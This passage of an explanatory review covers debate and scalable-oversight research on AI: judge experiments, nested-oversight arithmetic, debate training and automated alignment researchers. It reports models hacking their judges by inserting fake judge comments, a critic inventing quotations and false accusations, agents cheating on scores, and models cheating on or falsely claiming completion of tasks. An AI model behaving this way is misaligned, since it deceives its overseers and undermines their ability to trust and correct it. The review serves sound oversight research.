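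Judges were scored by *macro-F1* because, when most answers are right, a judge can get high accuracy by approving everything. Suppose 40 answers are wrong, and a judge rejects 24 of them along with 6 right ones. The judge has caught 60% of the wrong answers, and 80% of its rejections are correct. The F1 score for wrong answers is the harmonic mean of these two figures, 0.69. Macro-F1 is the average of that score and the corresponding score for right answers.

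Adding a critic raised macro-F1 in three of the five pairs of models. The gain was 14.0 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.6 debated with Opus 4.5 as judge, and either 7.3 or 14.0 for the strongest pair of Qwen models, depending on the judge's instructions. The other two pairs, both of weaker open models, gained nothing. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong answer is the kind of error that matters most in training, because rewarding the answer teaches the model to repeat it.

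According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. When the judge gpt-oss-20B heard only the proposer, it did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. When it also heard a critic, that fell to 16–31%, and it summarised the disagreement instead of investigating it. The two-condition explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairs.

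The successful pairs are good evidence that a critic can help a model judge a stronger model's solutions. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, but a critic helped it judge solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could solve 62.5%. The pairs are weaker evidence that this help is reliable, because nobody had trained the critics to win and they had no incentive to mislead the judge.

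### People as judges of questions outside their expertise

Carro and colleagues tested people on 100 pairs of claims about ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for the true claim and the other for the false one. Each made three statements of at most 100 words. Participants chose a claim before the debate and again afterward, so the researchers could see whether it had corrected them.

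Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance if the group had 92 people, which would fit the percentages. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

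The results were mixed when weaker models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both started at around 85%, so they had much less room to improve than the human judges did.

The researchers also tried juries, which some theorists have proposed as a defence against debaters who exploit one judge's habits. A weighted vote raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the jury methods significantly helped the models, even with more judges. When copies of the same model deliberated, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than one who alone had the wrong answer, so discussion among similar judges can apparently make a verdict worse. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern.

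Help from a model can also mislead people when no other model argues against it. Shi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet show people its three best answers to a question, in random order and each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, three-person committees with this help were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for committees without it. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of the other two was right, people rarely chose the right one. On a test about detecting deception, they did so in only 11% of the cases where they picked a listed answer. The study did not test debate, since no model argued against the top answer, and the comparison was observational. But it shows that people may fail to choose a correct alternative even when they are shown it.

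### What a wider gap does to oversight

In 2025, Engels and colleagues measured how the success of oversight changes as the supervised model becomes stronger relative to its overseer, which none of the experiments above did. They used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a task involving code backdoors, and wargames. They expressed the gap in ability between the two models in Elo points. They also studied *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap, but success fell in all four as the supervised model grew stronger.

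The Elo formula gives a rough idea of why the choice of game matters. If the game favoured neither side, an overseer rated 400 points below the model it oversees would win about 9% of the time. If lying were harder than refuting a lie, and this were worth 300 points to the overseer, the effective gap would shrink to 100 points and the overseer would win 36% of the time. With the same advantage at each step, splitting the 400-point gap into two steps of 200 would give each step a 64% chance of success, and both would succeed 41% of the time. Four steps of 100 points would each succeed 76% of the time, but all four would succeed only 33% of the time, because each extra step adds another chance to fail.

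Without the 300-point advantage, two steps would succeed only 6% of the time, which is worse than a single step. In this simplified calculation, nesting helps only if the game already favours the overseer. A growing gap eventually exceeds any fixed advantage, so oversight stays reliable only if the overseer improves too or the advantage grows with the models.

Honest debaters' advantage might grow as models become stronger, since Khan and colleagues found that honest debaters benefited more from extra persuasiveness than dishonest ones did. But Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study of model-written critiques in which larger models wrote better critiques but also gave answers that were harder to criticise. Which of these effects is larger probably depends on the task.

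### Training models to debate

According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), most earlier experiments measured how much debate improved the judge's accuracy compared with consultancy. For alignment, it matters at least as much whether a model improves when it is rewarded based on these verdicts. Training is also a harder test of the judge, because a model can try thousands of arguments and repeat the ones that work.

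Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to debate against itself, again about stories the judge could not read. They adapted a method that is simpler than full reinforcement learning and learns from pairs of better and worse arguments. The judge, another model they had trained, grew more accurate as the debaters learned to win. This agrees with what Khan and colleagues had found by selection but, like their result, it concerns a judge that lacks information.

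In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself and could see everything except the models' private reasoning.

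In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and her reward *r* is the share of eight verdicts that approve it. In debate, the same model also plays Bob, who writes a critique before the judge decides and receives 1 − *r*. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement. They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. A judge who approved everything would be right 75% of the time if 75% of solutions were correct, but would have a coefficient of 0.

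Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient and her own accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the coefficient held steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. This is valuable because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

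Debate improved reliability more than peak accuracy. Alice reached 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Even without Bob, she surpassed the judge's own 67%, so most of her gain over the judge came from ordinary training with a weaker judge. Bob also slowed training, partly because only half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems.

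The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. This sped up the hacking. Letting Alice rebut Bob's critique brought her accuracy almost back to the level she had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. This suggests that stronger debaters can partly make up for a weaker judge.

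The arguments the models learned to make were less reassuring. Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they can also keep Bob from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. When the judge was weakened, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Telling him to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, since he was rewarded only for winning. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, the same reward soon taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. A model that had learned misaligned goals in earlier training would be a harder test.

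In another experiment, the researchers trained Bob with the correct answers, either to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong or to convince the judge which they were. He learned to classify them accurately but made slow progress at convincing the judge. Recognizing a wrong solution was evidently easier than showing a weaker judge that it was wrong, even in mathematics, where a wrong solution usually contains a step that someone can point to.

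A parallel study by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a different result. According to Kenton and colleagues, its solutions also became more accurate, but its critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. They note that its Qwen3 model had nearly mastered the study's easier problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by shortening its reasoning. The set-ups differ so much that it's too early to say which result is typical.

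Other findings give reason to doubt that a better judge alone would solve the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, within one model family, weaker judges were hacked faster. But it also cites research in which more accurate math verifiers were still hacked during training, and a study in which tricks learned against one judge worked on judges from other families. Adding a second judge from a different company may therefore protect less than one would hope.

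Irving says that the plans of the leading AI companies include some version of scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) nevertheless finds no documented case of a frontier company using such protocols in production, so outsiders can judge the methods only from published experiments:

| Study | What was made stronger | What was held fixed | Change in the judge's accuracy | Bears on |
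|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Debaters, from GPT-4 to people | Human judges without the story | Debate: 78% to 84%. Consultancy: 80% to 74% | Reliability, for missing information |
| Khan and colleagues | Debaters, by selecting persuasive arguments | Judges without the story | Up in debate, down in consultancy | Reliability, for missing information |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Debaters, by self-play training | A judge model without the story | Up | Reliability, for missing information |
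| Elasky and colleagues | The help given to the judge, by adding a critic | Proposer and judge | Macro-F1 up 7 to 16 points in three pairs, no change in two | Reach |
| Carro and colleagues | The help given to the judge, by adding a debate | Human judges | 41.3% to 57.6% | Reach, weakly |
| Engels and colleagues | The overseen system | The overseer | Success fell in all four games | Reliability |
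| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | The debating model, by reinforcement learning | A weaker judge model | Correlation with the truth steadier with a critic than without | Mainly reliability |

### How many turns models can sustain

The debates in these experiments were short. Carro and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used three rounds, and Kenton and colleagues used at most three statements in total. Since a debate follows a single path through an argument, its length limits what it can settle. If each turn splits a claim into ten parts, three turns can reach any one of a thousand details, and six turns any one of a million.

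In his August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that models "can't get beyond a couple of turns" of mildly adversarial reasoning before their accuracy decays. People, by contrast, can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. He concluded that current experiments do not yet reach the conditions that matter for superintelligence. Irving has worked on debate since 2018, but his remarks are expert testimony rather than a published measurement.

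The published data support his view that later turns add little, but they show gains levelling off more than accuracy collapsing. In the model pairs where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped, all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement. Judges who also read the rebuttals gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their normal judge.

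*From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that solve optimisation problems by discussing them with each other. On one set of problems, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 79.3% after one round of discussion. Later rounds brought small gains on some sets and small losses on others, such as a drop from 93.4% to 92.5% between the second and third rounds. No weaker judge decided these discussions, so the results are not evidence about the reach or reliability of oversight. They only partly test how well models sustain an argument.

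Flat results after the first exchange could mean that models can't make good use of more turns, or that the judge already had what it needed. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weakened judge supports the second explanation, at least for one extra turn, because a rebuttal did help that judge. Programming problems and grid puzzles may also need few turns, since one counterexample can show that an answer is wrong.

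Too few turns can also be a problem. Kenton and colleagues note that in early experiments on QuALITY, one or two turns of debate between humans did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates human judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other's lies. To test Irving's claim properly, researchers would need to use questions that can't be settled in one exchange and measure accuracy after each turn in much longer debates.

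## Whether these methods answer the bitter lesson

Debates of two or three turns can't show how debate would work with far more capable models. Sutton's lesson is about the long run, so both sides have to argue partly from what kind of method debate is. Hoogland counts debate among the methods that turn compute into safety. Both Hoogland and Irving think theory can help people find such methods. Irving says researchers at the leading AI companies mostly expect more from training models, measuring how they behave and fixing what goes wrong than from theory. He says Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, shares that view, although Amodei co-wrote the original papers on both debate and iterated amplification.

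### The rules and the play

Sutton objected to building human knowledge of a domain into AI systems, and preferred search and learning. Developers who use debate decide who speaks when, what the judge sees and who earns the reward, but they leave the models to discover which arguments to make by playing. As the models improve, they can discover better arguments under the same rules. Sutton counts Go as a success for computation even though people wrote the rules of that game too.

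Go also helped inspire the debate method. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had worried that explicit reasoning would be too slow to build into AI systems. AlphaGo's success with explicit search gave them "some emotional licence" to design alignment methods in a similar way.

Unlike the rules of Go, which can't be wrong because they define winning, the rules of debate are a hypothesis about which game the truthful player will win. The hypothesis depends on beliefs about how reasoning works, namely that hard questions divide into easier ones, that one path through an argument is enough, and that a person can settle the question at the end of that path. The researchers who lost the speech recognition competition of the 1970s had equally plausible beliefs about words and phonemes.

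*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) questions whether these assumptions hold for alignment research itself. Deciding whether a new model is safe to release may require judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts could disagree about this or share a bias, so dividing the decision into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether they are.

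The answers to the parts also have to be combined correctly. Suppose ten papers support the conclusion that a model is safe, each has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion fails if at least five are wrong. If their errors are independent, that happens about 3% of the time. If all ten rest on one assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, it happens 20% of the time. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing protocols have no satisfactory way to handle errors linked like this. Irving, an inventor of debate, co-wrote the paper.

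Prover–estimator debate partly addresses this, because its guarantee for stable arguments holds however the errors are related. In this example, though, stability guarantees only that the conclusion fails at most 40% of the time. Such a guarantee is reassuring only if each paper is already very reliable.

The history of debate's rules is another reason for concern. Barnes's team changed them whenever a dishonest tactic worked, and Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques because their judge favoured long ones. Each change helped immediately but depended on a person noticing a particular problem. If every new generation of models needed more of these repairs, debate would start to resemble the knowledge-based chess programs. The protocols against obfuscated arguments are more promising in this respect, because one rule change covers every argument that meets a stated condition.

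Some built-in assumptions remain useful as computation grows. Convolution assumes that a pattern matters in the same way wherever it appears in an image, and modern vision networks still use it, although researchers have abandoned earlier methods that searched for edges and cylinders. The assumption that questions divide into parts is about as general. It may be wrong for some questions, and experiments can test this, but it isn't the kind of domain-specific knowledge Sutton warned about.

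### Where the ideas came from

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that outside disciplines deserve the credit. Irving, Christiano and Amodei were doing machine learning at OpenAI when they proposed debate. Amplification's training loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's, and DeepSeek apparently didn't draw on complexity theory when it developed a debate-like way of training models to write proofs. Irving's doctorate was in computational physics, and he worked at Pixar before he turned to AI. On this view, knowing a second field helps researchers, whichever field it is.

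Aaronson's experience gives the sceptic some support. He spent most of his career on quantum computing before OpenAI recruited him. After several years of work on alignment, he has only "a collection of vignettes" about what theorists can contribute, and no systematic answer. The best known is a way to watermark a language model's text. The model chooses words with the same probabilities as before, but a secret key replaces some of the randomness, so anyone who has the key can later recognise the text. OpenAI never deployed the method, but Google DeepMind deployed something very similar. A theorist from outside the field therefore did influence a product, but the watermark doesn't get stronger as models improve, and a user can remove it by asking for the text in French and putting it through a translation program.

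Other cases give more support to the outside discipline. Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs, later helped design self-proving models. Fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used, led to a simpler debate protocol and a limit on all protocols of its kind. The sceptic may be right about who tends to have the first idea, but people who knew the theory well were needed to repair ideas and find their limits.

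A more serious problem is that anyone who cites debate, amplification and prover–verifier games has picked them because they use a model's growing ability. If only one imported method in a hundred did so, a field that had tried three hundred could still produce three examples. Three examples are enough to refute the claim that imported ideas never scale, but not to estimate what share of them do, which someone dividing up a research budget needs to know. Estimating that share would require listing imported ideas before knowing how they had fared and then following all of them.

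### Recruiting other disciplines

The Alignment Project comes closest to such a test. UK AISI set up this £30 million programme to bring experts from other fields into alignment, and Irving made the case for it in a talk in October 2025. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a write-up of the talk by Lau, Holmes and Africa, estimates that alignment has received a few thousand person-years of work so far, most of it on a handful of approaches. A new approach is therefore more likely to produce useful results than it would be in a mature field.

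They also point out that public-key cryptography rests on a few ideas, chiefly that some operations are easy to perform but hard to reverse. Complexity theorists, economists or physicists might find an equally productive way to look at alignment. To attract them, alignment researchers should state well-posed problems in the language of each discipline and explain what each version leaves out.

Cryptography is also an example chosen for its success. Lau and colleagues concede that there is "a real chance that none of the bets work out". They add that even good evidence that alignment is hard would be useful, for instance to people deciding how much time the work needs. If the project reports its failures as carefully as its successes, it will provide a much less biased sample than three well-known methods.

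The write-up also describes two worlds that alignment researchers might be in. In "Adversaria", a capable system finds and exploits any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a method has to withstand the worst case. In "Basinland", training can settle on many different behaviours, and if a model starts close enough to good behaviour, training pulls it the rest of the way. Lau and colleagues don't know which is closer to the truth. Proofs that a method works against any opponent matter most in Adversaria, but trial and measurement may well be enough in Basinland. Much of the disagreement between theorists and the AI companies comes from expecting different worlds.

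### What the laboratories do

Irving describes the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring. Character training is meant to give a model generally good dispositions. Anthropic does this mainly by explaining values and adds a few firm rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules. For scalable oversight, the companies use models to help supervise other models, and choose between versions of this method by trial and error. Monitoring is meant to catch the bad behaviour that remains. Irving also believes that since about 2024 the companies have trained models on critiques that models write of their own answers, though he can't be certain because he hasn't worked at one of the companies in that period.

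In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained why the companies do hardly any theory. They have learned from decades of machine learning, and more recently from their own products, that trying things and keeping what works is effective. They used to be somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but they still don't, for what he calls cultural and historical reasons. He thinks they may be right, and that the world should pursue both approaches.

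Irving's disagreement with Amodei began in blackboard discussions in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. As Irving recalled more than seven years later, Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would generalise. Irving expected an abrupt change somewhere between human-level and superhuman ability, and all the training data comes from below that point. Bowkis and colleagues cite a related view from Amodei's February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that reinforcement learning on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve models at tasks that are hard to supervise.

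Irving distrusts generalisation partly because of Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The researchers trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer suggested that a far more capable model wouldn't make such a mistake. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with capability, but said that Anthropic's Claude Fable had recently mistaken his question about a rental contract for something like a cyberattack.

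He also mentioned evidence that favours Amodei. OpenAI found that training a model on a range of good behaviour improved its behaviour outside the training tasks. Other researchers had found that bad behaviour can spread too, when a model trained to write insecure code began to praise dictators. Nobody has data on whether good behaviour would also carry over to superhuman ability.

Irving's argument about mistakes is stronger than his anecdotes. At one stage, AlphaGo seemed superhuman when it played against current and earlier versions of itself, but then it lost heavily to a person. Its developers noticed, changed something and tried again. Failures of capability usually show up like this, as a weak model that nobody wants to use. A superhuman model with bad aims might do irreversible harm before anyone recognised the failure. Even if both kinds were equally common, developers could learn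 by trial and error only from failures of capability, as researchers could in Sutton's examples, such as chess.

The companies' preference for other methods is still some evidence against debate, because they have more computing power than anyone else and a strong reason to adopt a method that uses it well. But their experience comes from models whose work people can mostly judge, so it is weaker evidence about models whose work is too hard for people to judge. Irving has an interest in the dispute, because he leads an organisation that raises money for theory.

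### Automated alignment researchers

The companies' empirical approach may itself be a good example of Sutton's lesson. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents language models as a way to speed up research on scalable oversight. Anthropic's agents studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved on the results, and Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers.

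*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Kirchner had earlier led OpenAI's work on prover–verifier games. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a literature survey and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent tried again.

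The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed on each of three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined these figures with a geometric mean so that an agent couldn't do well by improving only some of them. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 2% on the third would score

$$\sqrt[3]{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.25,$$

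whereas the ordinary average would be 0.61.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. People had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents did better than the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

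The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The check for lost abilities was also loose. According to the version of the study on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by up to 12 percentage points. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

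One result closely fits Sutton's pattern. When Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea, these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Published work did seem to help. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29.4%, although this compares only one run of each kind. In another experiment, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the early version's score on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

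This is clearly an alignment method that can make use of more computation, and it needs no theorem. But people chose the faults and the tests. Chen and colleagues picked these faults because existing tests can measure them, and contrast them with problems that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. Their tasks, like chess and speech recognition, come with a score that shows the agents when they have improved.

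Without such a score, automated research could mislead the people who rely on it even if no agent meant to deceive them. Bowkis and colleagues explain that training agents to produce research that people approve of will tend to leave the errors people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no human researcher would make them, and copies of one model may repeat the same mistake across many papers. There are already signs of trouble on tasks that are easy to check. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time.

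Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies, better generalisation and scalable oversight, and find unsolved problems in both. People can't confirm that a model has generalised well to a task if they can't judge its work on that task. Automated research therefore doesn't remove the need for something like debate. A company that relied on agents to decide whether its next model was safe would need a trustworthy way to check the agents' conclusions.

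### Whether theory speeds up as well

Irving expects more capable models to speed up theory, perhaps more than they speed up experiments. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can reward a model for correct proofs without asking a person to judge them. Resolution's founders also expect fewer false results to survive if an idea has to pass both a proof and an experiment. They cite AI's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, as a sign that models can now do serious mathematics. If they are right, theory would benefit from search and learning, as Sutton recommends.

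The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is likewise most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about the arguments. He hopes that automating the first kind will help with the second. Both sides of the dispute between theorists and experimenters do some work that is easy to check and some that isn't, so his division doesn't match theirs.

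Much of alignment theory is conceptual in this sense. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't determine whether the definitions describe real debaters or real arguments. For example, a computer could have rejected the faulty proof in the first version of prover–estimator debate, but the researchers still had to find a better definition of stability. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say that today's models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They expect to need experiments even where a proof is correct.

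Some of their colleagues are more doubtful. A member of one research group writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that it isn't clear how much AI will help the group's work. The member also predicts that most AI safety research will be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and gives higher priority to delaying it.

Resolution launched as Sequent. Irving explained that the founders renamed it two weeks later because a new formal verification company already had that name. They hope to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. They have stayed outside the AI companies partly because they think safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They also want to be free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles.

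Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, welcomed the launch in his newsletter (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). He thinks that watching for failures and fixing them works tolerably well for today's models, but that people will need better alignment techniques before AI systems build large parts of their successors on their own. Amodei's confidence in generalisation, as Irving remembers it, is therefore not the only view among Anthropic's leaders.

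Resolution's founders concede that no theory non-profit has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. Irving hopes to change this by giving companies pairs of training methods, one that provably fails in a simplified setting and one that provably succeeds. The companies would then have to test whether the difference holds at full scale.
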